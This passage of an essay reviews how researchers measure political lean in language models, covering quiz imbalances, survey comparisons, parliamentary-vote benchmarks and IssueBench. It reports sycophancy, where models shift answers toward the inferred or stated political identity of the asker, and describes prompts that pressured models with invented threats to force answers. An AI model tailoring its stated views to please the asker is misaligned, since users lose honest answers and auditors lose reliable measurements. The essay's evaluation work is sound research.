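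Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found a similar imbalance when they coded the statements by hand. They counted 36 statements on which agreement is right-wing, 20 on which it is left-wing and 6 with no political content. On the social axis alone, they counted 25 right-wing and 10 left-wing. Since only one statement has no weight on the official site, at least five of the six they considered non-political affect a respondent's score.

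Törnberg and Schimmel scored six models with their own coding, on a scale from −2 to +2 with equal weights. Agreeing counts as right-leaning on 36 of the 62 items and left-leaning on 20, so answering "agree" to everything would give (36 − 20)/62, or +0.26. The models scored between −1.23 and −0.42, though most of them crossed to the right when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the imbalance makes the left-leaning result more convincing, because a habit of agreeing would have pushed the models to the right. This is a good argument for models that tend to agree, but the same imbalance exaggerates the left lean of a model that tends to disagree.

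Strong answers can cancel out to a score near zero, as in the constructed example earlier, and so can answers unrelated to the statements. Debevc and colleagues looked for both in the individual answers of eight open models made by Google and Alibaba. The smallest, Gemma 3 1B, scored near the centre even though it chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on almost 80% of statements. Its answers pointed left and right equally often, so its score isn't evidence of centrist views. About 70% of the largest Gemma model's answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction.

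When the researchers told that larger model to answer as a centrist, it mostly gave milder versions of the same views. On economic statements, the share of strong answers fell from 61% to 21%, but the share of left-leaning answers fell only from 71% to 64%.

However carefully a respondent answers, the test's author decides where the centre is. Nobody has shown that (0, 0) is the average position of voters in any country. The Political Compass notes that a few critics want it to "blow with prevailing political winds and narrow the actual parameters", but its owners have kept the centre where it is. CelebrityTypes, which makes the competing Political Coordinates Test, claims in *why we made the political coordinates test* (2016) to have set its centre at that of Western democracies. It complains that a rival test, presumably the Political Compass, labels almost every party right-wing and authoritarian.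 Its evidence for its own centre is thin, since it rests on politicians having taken the quiz and landed where expected. But a quiz that puts nearly every party in one corner does have an unusual centre. If the Political Compass does this, a model that scores a neutral (0, 0) on it would be to the left of most parties.

### Forcing an answer

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* by Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) did the most to turn researchers against forcing models to choose one of the test's four options. They found 12 earlier articles that had given the test to language models. In ten of them, the prompt told the model to choose an option. They asked what ten models of the time would do without that instruction.

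Most of the models didn't choose an option. Three of the four OpenAI models never picked one, and the fourth did so for only 1 of the 62 statements. The most compliant, an early Mistral model, picked one 76% of the time. The researchers read 100 of the replies that didn't fit the format. In 95 of them the model wrote that it could not have opinions, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. Only 6 were plain refusals. The usual reply was therefore a balanced discussion, which the test can't score.

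They also tried stronger pressure, up to a prompt saying that the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die if the model didn't choose. Mistral's older model complied every time. The two GPT-4 models almost never did, and Meta's Llama 2 models stopped complying once the prompt threatened bad consequences. These results are dated, since nearly all the chatbots in the Brookings tests described earlier complied after a reminder or two.

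Small changes of wording also changed the scores. Röttger and colleagues put the same statements to two models with ten versions of the opening phrase, such as "What is your opinion on" and "How do you perceive". Mistral's score ranged from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5), and GPT-3.5's from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). Each shift is about 3 points, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the site's 2020 chart. Given the weights above, reversing three economic answers is enough to move a score that far. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral to 14. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten phrasings, so the direction of the lean was more stable than its size.

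In a final experiment, the two models wrote short free-text pieces on each statement, such as blog posts or answers to a reporter, and had to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 moved from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements and Mistral on 23, and neither moved the other way on any. Röttger and colleagues describe the result as a shift towards more right-leaning and libertarian answers.

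The libertarian part of that shift may come from the test's imbalance. Working back from the reported percentages, 11 of GPT-3.5's 13 changes on social statements were in the libertarian direction, as were 9 of Mistral's 13. If agreeing is authoritarian on 31 of the 43 social statements, a model that became more inclined to disagree with everything would move in the libertarian direction on about 72% of them, or about 9 in every 13. The economic axis is balanced, so the same tendency shouldn't favour either side there. On that axis, 4 of GPT-3.5's 6 changes and 7 of Mistral's 10 were to the right, but with so few changes, that could easily be chance.

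Refusals are a particular problem with this test because the site returns a score only when all 62 statements have answers. The researcher has to fill in any missing answer or discard the run. In a 2024 study, David Rozado used a program that repeated a statement up to ten times and, if the model kept refusing, chose an answer at random. Random answers average zero, which pulls the score towards the centre. Three refusals on economic statements would move a model that otherwise answers strongly left about 1.7 points to the right on average.

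### Prompt wording and further training

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, looked for other things that change a model's score. They gave the test to four small open models with Röttger's ten opening phrases. Varying the settings that control how the program picks each next word made almost no difference. The opening phrase had a significant effect on the economic score, but not on every model's social score. In a repeat of the experiment on 8 Values, a similar quiz with four axes, the opening phrase affected all four scores.

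They also fine-tuned each model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts. They used eight datasets, four with political text and four without, and collected 2,693 test results. Fine-tuning usually changed the scores, with exceptions such as the economic score of a model called Falcon. More surprisingly, the kind of text made no clear difference. If we add up their results for both axes, non-political text significantly shifted scores in 26 of 32 comparisons and political text in 24 of 32.

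Kamal and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the test, since people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae. Their reasoning seems right, though incomplete. Any further training may slightly change how readily a model agrees with statements, which would move its social score without changing its political content. Shifts were more common on the social axis (28 of 32 comparisons) than on the economic one (22 of 32), which weakly supports this explanation.

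Kamal's comparison sorted datasets only by whether the text was political and counted only whether a score moved, so it did not test whether data favouring one side moves a model toward that side. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on left- or right-coded data. The model started in the left-libertarian quadrant. A version trained on left-coded economic data scored (−10.00, −9.49), and one trained on right-coded economic data scored (−4.00, −6.62). A version labelled "Music-Right" scored (+3.38, +6.10), and on a German party-matching quiz it agreed most with the rightmost party in parliament. An economic score of −10.00 is the end of the axis, so the model must have given the most left-wing answer to essentially all 18 economic statements. The Political Compass can therefore detect a large political change in a model, but Kamal's results cast doubt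 on whether a shift of a point or two has any political meaning.

### Reasons to use the test anyway

The practical argument for using the Political Compass Test is strong. For *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven models answer it while playing 200,000 fictional characters, once as written and twice more with a political label added, which produced about 260 million answers. Generating that many free-text replies would have been far too expensive, even before grading them. When the researchers added the label "right-authoritarian" to the characters, all seven models moved right and towards authority, as they should have if the test works. The label "left-libertarian" worked less well, and three of the four smaller models moved to the right on economics.

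A fixed list also makes it possible to follow models over time. The journalist Maxim Lott's website, Tracking AI, gives chatbots the test every day and publishes all their answers. His main defence of the test is that its questions haven't changed for decades, so results remain comparable. He judges its accuracy by how he and people he knows have scored, and he invites readers to suggest a better quiz. If a chatbot refuses to respond to a statement ten times, the site uses the last answer it did give. This avoids gaps in the chart, but some of the answers behind the current day's score may come from an older version of the model.

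The better scientific defence of the Political Compass Test is that other quizzes also place models left of centre. Rozado's 2024 study gave eleven political orientation tests to 24 models, and most of the models' answers came out left of centre, according to the summary in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026). Filling in refusals at random could not have caused this, because random answers push scores towards the middle. Bernardelle and colleagues cite Rozado's result to justify relying on the Political Compass alone.

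In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the Political Compass, the 70-item 8 Values and the 46-item SapplyValues, ten times each. About 96% of the models landed in the left-libertarian quadrant of the Political Compass. They also tested seven newer models with Röttger's ten opening phrases. Differences between models accounted for 96.9% of the variation in the economic score, and the phrasing for 0.5%.

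This is hard to reconcile with the instability Röttger found unless newer models are steadier, which they probably are. The percentages also depend on which models are compared. When their scores differ widely, a one-point shift from wording is a small share of the total variation, even if it would matter a lot to someone comparing two similar models. The study also varied only the opening phrase. Debevc and colleagues changed the instructions, answer labels and language too, and found noticeable shifts from nearly all of them in every model except the smallest.

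The test is easy to run and good enough for a coarse comparison, such as checking whether a new model scores far from its predecessors. It's much less suitable for showing that one company's model is a point closer to neutral than another's.

### Whether agreement between quizzes counts as confirmation

Eleven quizzes that give the same answer sound like eleven pieces of evidence. They would be if each had its own independent errors, where an error is the difference between a quiz's result and what a perfectly representative set of questions would give. But if the quizzes favour the same issues and present them in the same way, they will tend to be wrong together. When the errors of $k$ quizzes all correlate with one another at $\rho$, averaging the quizzes is worth only as much as averaging

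$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With eleven quizzes and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 11/6, or fewer than two. The 0.5 is only an illustration, as nobody has measured the real figure. It is unlikely to be near zero, though. Sakhawat and colleagues acknowledge that their quizzes are rooted in Western political philosophy, and all three ask for agreement with short, general statements. Some of the quizzes in this research also have modest scientific credentials. Röttger and colleagues point out that the website hosting the Political Coordinates Test, which several studies used, also has a quiz on which of seven Greek gods the user resembles.

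Sakhawat and colleagues report correlations that support the economic axis more than the social one. Across models, the Political Compass economic score correlated at 0.92 with the economic score from 8 Values and at 0.91 with the one from SapplyValues, so all three quizzes put the models in nearly the same order. But these correlations don't depend on where each quiz puts its centre. If the Political Compass centre were three points further left, every model would score three points further right and the correlation would still be 0.92. The high correlations are therefore good evidence of which models are to the left of others, but they provide almost no evidence that any of them is left of centre.

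Despite its label, the social axis measures cultural views more than views on authority. Its correlation with the SapplyValues scale for progressive against conservative culture was reported as both 0.72 and 0.64, while its correlation with the scale for authority was only 0.03. This isn't surprising, since many of the statements are about sex, religion and raising children. When a study reports that a model is "libertarian" on the Political Compass, it is safer to read this as "culturally progressive", because the model might still favour a powerful state.

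Questions chosen differently would provide better confirmation. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares 66 models on Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, and on proposals from Swiss national referendums. On Smartvote, the models agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and were significantly left of centre in 9 of 13 policy areas. On the referendum proposals, they agreed most with two parties of the centre and centre-right, and their agreement with the left fell sharply.

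The study attributes the difference to abstraction: models endorse progressive principles but become more cautious when they see concrete trade-offs and counterarguments. This explanation isn't certain, because the two sources also differ in other ways, including the issues they cover. Two of the models also voted no regardless of which side made the proposal, and averaging over proposals could easily make that look like moderation.

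## Questions from opinion surveys and parliamentary votes

Unlike the quizzes, opinion surveys let a measurer compare a model with a real electorate. Thousands of people have answered the same questions and told the pollster which party they support, so the measurer doesn't need to rely on a quiz author's judgment of which answers are left-wing. Parliamentary votes let the measurer compare the model with parties in the same way. But pollsters and politicians have already chosen the questions, by deciding what to ask and what to propose.

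### Comparing a model with survey respondents

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021. Pew ran the polls on its American Trends Panel, a standing group of about 10,000 randomly recruited American adults. The resulting dataset, OpinionQA, includes the answers of the whole sample and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats, Mormons and people over 65.

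The researchers gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they looked at the probability that a model assigned to each option's letter as the next piece of text, rather than collecting a written answer. This gave them a spread of answers to compare with the spread among people.

Most survey options have an order, such as from "a great deal" to "not at all". If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is nearer to the group than one that answers "not at all", and the measure should reflect that. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement of probability, counted in steps along the options, that turns one spread of answers into the other. With $N$ ordered options, and $F(k)$ for the share of answers that fall on the first $k$ options, the distance on a scale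 from 0 to 1 is

$$d(P,Q) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \left|F_P(k) - F_Q(k)\right|$$

Here is an invented question with four options, from A (strongly favour) to D (strongly oppose).

| | A | B | C | D | Running totals after A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | .50 | .30 | .15 | .05 | .50, .80, .95 |
| Republicans | .10 | .20 | .30 | .40 | .10, .30, .60 |
| Model | .30 | .50 | .20 | 0 | .30, .80, 1.00 |

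The model's running totals differ from the Democrats' by .20, 0 and .05, and from the Republicans' by .20, .50 and .40. The distances are

$$d_{\text{Dem}} = \frac{.20 + 0 + .05}{3} \approx 0.08 \qquad d_{\text{Rep}} = \frac{.20 + .50 + .40}{3} \approx 0.37$$

so the model is much closer to the Democrats on this question. The two parties are 0.42 apart.

A model can be close to a group without sharing its opinions. A model that chose among the four options at random would be 0.25 from the Democrats and 0.17 from the Republicans. It would count as closer to the Republicans only because the Republicans in this example are more divided.

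Santurkar and colleagues defined a model's alignment with a group as 1 minus the distance, averaged over all questions. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained on human feedback, scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with very conservative people. The older davinci, without that training, scored between 0.77 and 0.79 with every ideological group. The newer model therefore leaned towards liberals, but it was further from them than davinci was from any ideological group. It usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option (its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time), while real liberals disagree with one another.

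These models are now outdated, but some findings are still useful warnings. The gap between most models and the US public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Models that sided with liberals overall still sided with conservatives on religion. Santurkar and colleagues described their question set as a probe, not a benchmark to optimise, because a model that copied public opinion perfectly would also copy the public's prejudices. They left open whether multiple-choice results would carry over to conversation.

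### The same survey with fewer questions

Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the comparison in April 2026 with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used the same 15 Pew polls. For each of the 1,540 items with separate answers from Democratic and Republican respondents, they recorded which party the model was closer to. Every model was closer to the Democrats on a majority of items, but the size of the majority depended heavily on which items they counted.

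| Items counted | Share on which the six models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| All 1,540 | 57–63% |
| The 500 with the largest partisan gaps | 70–77% |
| The 293 with a partisan gap above 0.2 | 75–82% |

Someone could correctly report from the same experiment that the models side with Democrats on three in five questions, counting all of them, or on four in five, counting only the high-gap group. The totals imply that the share was only between 51% and 60% on the 1,247 questions outside that group.

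The larger figure is probably the better measure of political lean. When 52% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans answer yes, a model that answers yes counts as closer to the Democrats, but that answer is almost no evidence of its politics. Hundreds of such items pull the share towards 50%. A model with no lean should score about 50% on either list, so choosing items with large gaps did not create the lean. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites other work that also found the left lean especially on highly polarised topics.

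Filtering questions by the gap between the parties' answers doesn't remove those on which majorities of both parties agree. For example, on background checks for private gun sales, a model that always answers yes is 0.08 from the Democrats and 0.30 from the Republicans, so the question counts towards a Democratic lean. Researchers could report such questions separately.

### The effect of who seems to be asking

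For the 500 items with the largest gaps, Törnberg and Schimmel also varied who appeared to be asking. In one version, they put "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" before the question. The share of items on which the models were closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved furthest and ended up closer to Republicans on about 85% of items.

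A matching sentence from a progressive Democrat raised the share only to 85–93%. Measured by distance, the move to the right was about eight times as large as the move to the left. The original lean explains part of this asymmetry, since a model that already answers much like a Democrat has little room to move closer. A sentence introducing the asker as a university researcher auditing AI changed the share by no more than five points.

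That last result makes sense if the models already assume a researcher is asking the bare question. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the likely asker, the models described a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst in 94% of the 353 usable responses, usually citing the multiple-choice format as the clue. They also asked each model which answer the asker wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan items. With no introduction, the models named the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time and the Republicans' 11% of the time. They named the Democrats' option 87% of the time with the progressive introduction and 19% with the conservative one.

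Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the left lean is real under the usual prompts. They do not claim that it would disappear under a neutral prompt, which they doubt anyone could define. But they reject the idea that a single prompt measures a fixed political position. They think the score partly reflects how the model adapts to the person it infers is asking, so an audit should vary the asker and report the results.

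There is strong evidence that the models adapt when told who is asking, but weaker evidence that adaptation explains their default lean. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the models rated the default asker 3.9, barely left of the midpoint. They may have named the Democratic option as the expected answer because they would have given that answer anyway. When Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a student or a retiree, the answers hardly changed. The largest of these shifts was 0.035 in distance, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican on the same items.

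It's also unclear how far the models treated "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to role-play. Törnberg and Schimmel concede that this probably contributes. They argue that it isn't the whole explanation, partly because the models that leaned furthest left at first also moved furthest right, with a correlation of 0.80 across the six. But role-play would produce the same pattern, because if every model can imitate a Republican passably, they all end up in roughly the same place, and the ones that started furthest from it move the most.

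Cutting the list from 1,540 items to 293 raised the Democratic share by 12 to 25 points, depending on the model. One sentence about the asker had a larger effect, changing the share by at least 28 points.

### How a pollster's agenda enters the score

Törnberg and Schimmel took their questions from Santurkar and colleagues, who had taken them from the Pew Research Center. Pew wrote them to inform Americans about their country and had no reason to make them a balanced test of a chatbot. Pew says it considers current events and what will be relevant to the public, policymakers and the media when choosing topics. It also repeats older questions to see whether opinion has changed.

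In a talk titled *How Public Opinion Research Organizations Work*, Pew staff members Keeter and Weisel (2019) listed "news judgment" and timeliness among the journalistic conventions Pew values, and named the media and policymakers as its core audiences. Pew's main funder is the Pew Charitable Trusts. Pew accepts no commissioned projects and keeps full editorial control, so there is little reason to suspect that a sponsor is adding questions. But a subject that editors and legislators ignore is less likely to get a poll, however much it divides people.

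OpinionQA reflects this agenda. The poll on gender and leadership supplied 139 questions, while the one labelled "political views" supplied 77, about 5% of the total. Santurkar and colleagues classified 73 questions as being about guns, 4 about the justice system and 3 about the military. A plain average over items would therefore give guns about 18 times as much weight as the justice system. This imbalance arose because Pew happened to devote an entire poll to guns in April 2017, not because anyone chose that weighting.

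Some survey questions make sense only for a person. One asks how many of the guns in the respondent's home are kept loaded, and another asks how far the respondent trusts a spouse to handle money. A model has no guns or spouse, so its answers are noise, but the distance formula still counts them. Filtering by partisan gap removes some of these questions but could keep others, since Democrats and Republicans may well store their guns differently.

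None of the 15 polls took place in 2020, and the last was in July 2021, before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* and before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Because the human answers come from these polls, a 2026 model that scores as closer to Democrats is closer to the Democrats of 2017–2021. On an issue where the parties have since moved, a comparison with today's Democrats and Republicans could give a different result.

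Pew isn't the only pollster whose priorities differ from its respondents'. *Opinion polling and the measurement of Americans' attitudes regarding education* examined questions from 1969 to 2013 in a long-running US poll about schools, and found that the issues pollsters asked about most often were typically not the ones respondents called the biggest problem. Barabas (2016) similarly found that, across policy as a whole, opinion surveys often contain no questions about tangible policy options. He was studying whether governments follow public opinion, and his answer depended on whether he started from the issues in surveys or the issues before Congress. Researchers measuring political lean face the same choice, and most have started from surveys because surveys contain human answers.

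### Choosing survey items by theory

Researchers can also use a definition of left and right to select questions from a survey. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) picked political items from the joint questionnaire of the European Values Study and the World Values Survey, which researchers have used for decades to compare attitudes across countries. They wanted a questionnaire with documented development and testing, which the Political Compass Test lacks. Following work in political science, they scored economic and cultural questions separately. They also treated ideology as a set of connected and stable ideas, so a model that agreed with both a statement and its opposite would not count as leaning either way.

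They put 89 statements, including those from the Political Compass, to 11 models. Each statement appeared in its original form, in a reworded form and in a form rewritten to express the other side's view. Combined with ten ways of introducing the statement and three repeats, this produced 88,110 answers, mostly in free text. A second model classified each answer as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. For each side, the researchers subtracted the share of disagreement from the share of agreement, and the lean is then

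$$\frac{\text{Bias}_{\text{right}} - \text{Bias}_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right).

The change of instrument altered the size of the lean more than its direction. No model came out clearly on the right with either set. The Political Compass made GPT-3.5 look further left than the survey items did, and it exaggerated the cultural lean of several smaller models. The two instruments also ranked the models differently. The rank correlations were 0.71 on economics and 0.6 on culture, which means that of the 55 possible pairs of models, the instruments disagreed about which was further left in 8 pairs on economics and 11 on culture. That is tolerable for a rough ordering and poor for a league table. (The models date from 2023 or thereabouts, so the scores themselves are out of date.)

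Faulborn and colleagues illustrate the difference with two statements about welfare. GPT-3.5 agreed with the Political Compass statement that people who can work but refuse to "should not expect society's support", and with the survey statement that government should take more responsibility for ensuring that everyone is provided for. The first answer counts as right-wing and the second as left-wing. The researchers attribute this to the framing, which is plausible. But a person could sincerely hold both views, and a model that tends to agree with any statement would give the same two answers.

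One limitation of the theory-based selection is that Faulborn and colleagues used the survey's questions but not its respondents' answers. Two of the researchers themselves labelled the statements as left or right, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. A model therefore scores zero when it agrees equally with the statements they labelled left and right. Zero doesn't represent the average position of any public, although the survey data could have supplied one.

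The left and right labels on survey items can be contentious too. One item praises a strong leader who doesn't have to bother with parliament and elections, and the version written for the other side of politics calls for a leader who is accountable to them. One of these has to count as left-wing, presumably the second. A preference for elections is then scored as left-wing, which many conservative voters would find insulting. Comparing the model with actual respondents would have shown how far the left and right differ on this item.

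### Taking every parliamentary motion

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) presents three benchmarks built from parliamentary motions, which are formal proposals that ask the government to do something or express a view. The researchers object that quizzes and voting guides contain only a few dozen statements chosen by experts, and they claim to reduce selection bias by including all motions voted on in a given period. Because each party's vote is on record, they don't have to label any motion as left or right.

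| | PoliBiasNL (Netherlands) | PoliBiasNO (Norway) | PoliBiasES (Spain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motions or other initiatives | 2,701 | 10,584 | 2,480 |
| Years | 2022–2024 | 2018–2024 | 2016–2025 |
| Parties | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| Models agreed most with | Socialists, Party for the Animals, GroenLinks–PvdA, DENK | Red Party, Socialist Left, Greens | Left-wing parties |
| Models agreed least with | PVV, Forum for Democracy | Conservatives, Progress Party | People's Party, Vox |

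The researchers removed each motion's preamble, which often contains persuasive language, and kept only the part that proposes action. They then told the models to vote for or against it. On Spanish motions, the models could also abstain. A vote for counts as +1, a vote against as −1 and an abstention as 0.

To place the models on a political map, Chen and colleagues used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties on scales from 0 to 10. One scale covers economic left and right. The other runs from green and libertarian values to traditional and authoritarian ones. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts a party's expert rating from its votes. Its predictions have the form

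$$\hat{y} = \bar{y} + \sum_j b_j (x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

where $x_j$ is the vote on motion $j$, $\bar{x}_j$ is the parties' average vote on it, $\bar{y}$ is their average rating and $b_j$ is the weight that the fitting gives to the motion. To check it, they left out one party at a time and predicted its rating from the others. The votes accounted for 81% to 97% of the differences in ratings. They then fed the language models' votes into the same formula.

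Chen and colleagues describe the models as centre-left on economics and progressive on culture in all three countries. This fits Norway well, where the models landed near the Labour Party and the parties to its left. It fits the Dutch map less well, because the models scored about 4 to 6 on economics, the middle of the scale, and about 5 to 6 on culture, where the progressive parties scored 1 to 2. However, the same models' votes agreed most with those of the Dutch left.

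A habit of voting "for" might explain some of this mismatch. Suppose one party supports 70% of motions and another supports 30%. A model that votes for everything agrees with the first party 70% of the time and with the second 30% of the time, a 40-point gap that involves no political judgement. The formula above would also give this model the same position on the map whatever the motions were about. Chen and colleagues do not compare their models with a voter who always says yes. That baseline would be easy to add, and the agreement figures are hard to interpret without it. Testing the formula on parties doesn't show that it works for small language models, because parties vote coherently and the models may not.

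This problem affects another of their experiments less. They gave the models the same motions but attributed each one to a named party, and measured how much support rose or fell. Most models supported a motion less when told it came from a right-wing party, and GPT-4o mini did so in all three countries. Because the text of each motion stays the same, neither the choice of motions nor a constant tendency to vote yes can cause the difference. However, the experiment measures how models respond to party names, not which policies they favour.

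All these results describe old models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Apart from the OpenAI models, they are small enough to run on a single graphics card. None of them is close to what people use at the end of 2026. The benchmarks could be rerun on current models with little effort, which is an advantage of the design.

### Whether "every motion" avoids selection

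The Dutch set is much too small to contain every motion. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, tabled 5,010 motions in 2022. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Staat van de Kamer 2024* (2025), the house adopted 45% of the motions tabled that year and 55% of those it voted on, which implies about 2,250 adopted motions and 4,100 votes. PoliBiasNL has only 2,701 motions from three years, about two thirds of the number voted on in that one year. Chen and colleagues don't explain the gap. It matters if the program that collected the motions missed particular kinds of debate rather than missing motions at random.

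Even a complete set of motions would reflect choices, because parties decide what to table. In September 2025, for example, the leader of DENK, a party with strong support among Muslim voters, tabled several motions on the safety of mosques, discrimination against Muslims, child poverty and an arms embargo against Israel. These are legitimate subjects, but a party that tables many motions puts more of its own concerns, in its own words, into the test than a party that prefers to work through ministers. The number of motions on a subject reflects how useful parties found it to raise, not how much it matters or how deeply it divides the country.

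Dutch politicians have complained about the number of motions, which rose from around 1,000 a year at the turn of the century to more than 4,000 a year since 2018, according to Tweede Kamer papers on a proposed cap. The MP behind the proposal wrote that motions which merely express a view are usually superfluous at best, and at worst serve to needle other parties. The cap would have roughly halved the total, which would have changed any benchmark made from the motions even if the political positions of the parties and models stayed the same.

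Routine business is a further difficulty. One motion from January 2025 asks the government to let parents harmed by the childcare benefits scandal see their own files. Though serious for those parents, the motion has no obvious left-wing or right-wing answer. PoliBiasNL counts such a motion the same as one on asylum or nuclear power. If a share $u$ of the motions pass unanimously, they add the same amount to a model's agreement with every party, so the gap between its agreement with any two parties shrinks to $(1-u)$ times the gap on the remaining motions. If 40% of the votes were unanimous, a 50-point gap on the rest would shrink to 30 points. The same dilution occurs in the full set of Pew items.

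Keeping only the important votes reintroduces selection. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), a study in which models imitated politicians, kept only votes that had their own press release and a debate devoted solely to them. These neutral-sounding conditions excluded the votes on the EU's migration and asylum package because parliament had debated the whole package at once, even though migration is one of the most divisive subjects in European politics.

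The choice of years also matters, because a party votes differently in government than in opposition. The animal rights group Dier&Recht's *Stemgedrag diervriendelijke moties tijdens Rutte III* (2021) counted how often Dutch parties supported motions that it considered good for animals. The Labour Party, PvdA, supported 35% of them while it was in government and 71% in the next term, when it was in opposition. Support from the social-liberal party D66 fell from 58% in opposition to 23% in government. Labour's views on animals are unlikely to have changed that much. Coalition parties mostly vote against motions that would embarrass their own ministers.

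How often parties vote together also changes over time. Louwerse and Otjes (2011) found that the centre-right VVD and the far-right PVV voted alike 65% of the time between 2006 and 2010, and 77% of the time afterwards, when the PVV had agreed to support a VVD-led government. A model that voted exactly like the VVD in both periods would seem to have moved 12 points closer to the far right.

All three parliamentary sets cover a change of government. In the Netherlands, D66 left office and the PVV entered it in July 2024, so PoliBiasNL mixes each party's behaviour in government with its behaviour in opposition. Researchers could reduce this problem by reporting results separately for each government's term and checking whether the models' positions stay the same. If a model seems to move towards whichever parties are in opposition, the likely cause is its tendency to answer yes.

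## Open-ended requests from chat logs and AI companies' test sets

Researchers and AI companies have moved towards testing models with open-ended requests like the ones users make, because few people ask a chatbot to vote on a Dutch motion or to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". Users ask for an essay, an explanation or sometimes an opinion. Quiz answers are a poor guide to what they read in response, since the experiments with the Political Compass Test showed that a model can agree with a statement when it picks an option and argue against it when it writes a blog post.

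Someone still has to choose the requests. Researchers who take them from chat logs (records of real conversations) get whatever users of a few websites happened to ask at the time. Companies that write their own have to decide which topics to include.

### From chat logs to 2.49 million prompts

*IssueBench*, by Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (preprint 2025, journal version April 2026), introduced a set of 2.49 million prompts that ask for help with writing. The researchers started from the opening messages in five datasets of conversations. The two largest, LMSYS-1m and WildChat, supplied about 93% of the messages. LMSYS-1m holds a million conversations with 25 models on one website, and WildChat holds 652,100 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from people who got free access in return for sharing their chats. The other three are ShareGPT, from a browser plugin for sharing ChatGPT conversations; a dataset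 Anthropic collected for training; and PRISM, which researchers collected to capture diverse preferences.

| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Collect all opening messages | 1.77 million messages |
| Keep English, drop coding and other clearly irrelevant requests | 408,100 messages |
| Keep messages that GPT-4 classed as political | 32,100 messages |
| Group similar messages by software, with at least 15 to a group | 19,600 messages in 396 groups |
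| Remove groups of spam, very toxic requests, mere formats and forecasts | 212 groups, with one issue taken from each |

A message counted as political if it was about any matter of public concern that is, or once was, the subject of debate or collective decision-making. This is looser than any criterion for a contested question discussed earlier, because nobody has to disagree about the matter today. Two people labelled a sample of 1,000 messages and found 75 relevant and 80 borderline. GPT-4 then kept about 7.9% of all the messages, close to the 7.5% that the people had found clearly relevant, so it probably dropped most of the borderline ones. Including them would have roughly doubled the number of messages kept.

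The grouping step filters issues by salience, because it kept only those that appeared in at least 15 similar messages. This discarded 39% of the political messages. The remaining issues all have the same weight, whether they appeared in 15 messages or 540. Removing the 39 very toxic groups (one was "Anti-LGBTQ sentiments") is understandable, but it could exclude more of one side's requests than the other's.

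The wording of the prompts came from 8,700 requests for writing help that GPT-4 picked out of the logs. Four graduate students turned these into templates by replacing the issue with a placeholder and removing any slant, but they kept the typos. For example, a request for a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became a request for a "poeem" about whatever issue fills the placeholder. More than half of the templates (54%) needed edits beyond replacing the issue, so they are somewhat less realistic than the original requests. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 3,916 templates.

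Each issue has three framings: neutral ("capitalism"), positive ("capitalism being good") and negative ("capitalism being bad"). Combining everything gives

$$212 \text{ issues} \times 3 \text{ framings} \times 3{,}916 \text{ templates} = 2{,}490{,}576 \text{ prompts}$$

though the experiments used a sample of 1,000 templates, or 636,000 prompts.

Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, rated each reply from 1 (only favourable to the issue) to 5 (only unfavourable), with 3 for neutral or ambivalent. Replies that overwhelmingly favour one side but briefly mention the other get a 2 or a 4, and refusals form a separate class. The classifier scored 0.77 against human labels, on a measure where 1 is perfect, and 0.88 when the researchers merged 1 with 2 and 4 with 5. It often misjudged how one-sided a reply was but almost never mistook a favourable reply for an unfavourable one. Its ratings are therefore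 good enough for finding the direction of a stance, but less reliable for comparing the strength of that stance between two models.

### Consensus issues and contested ones

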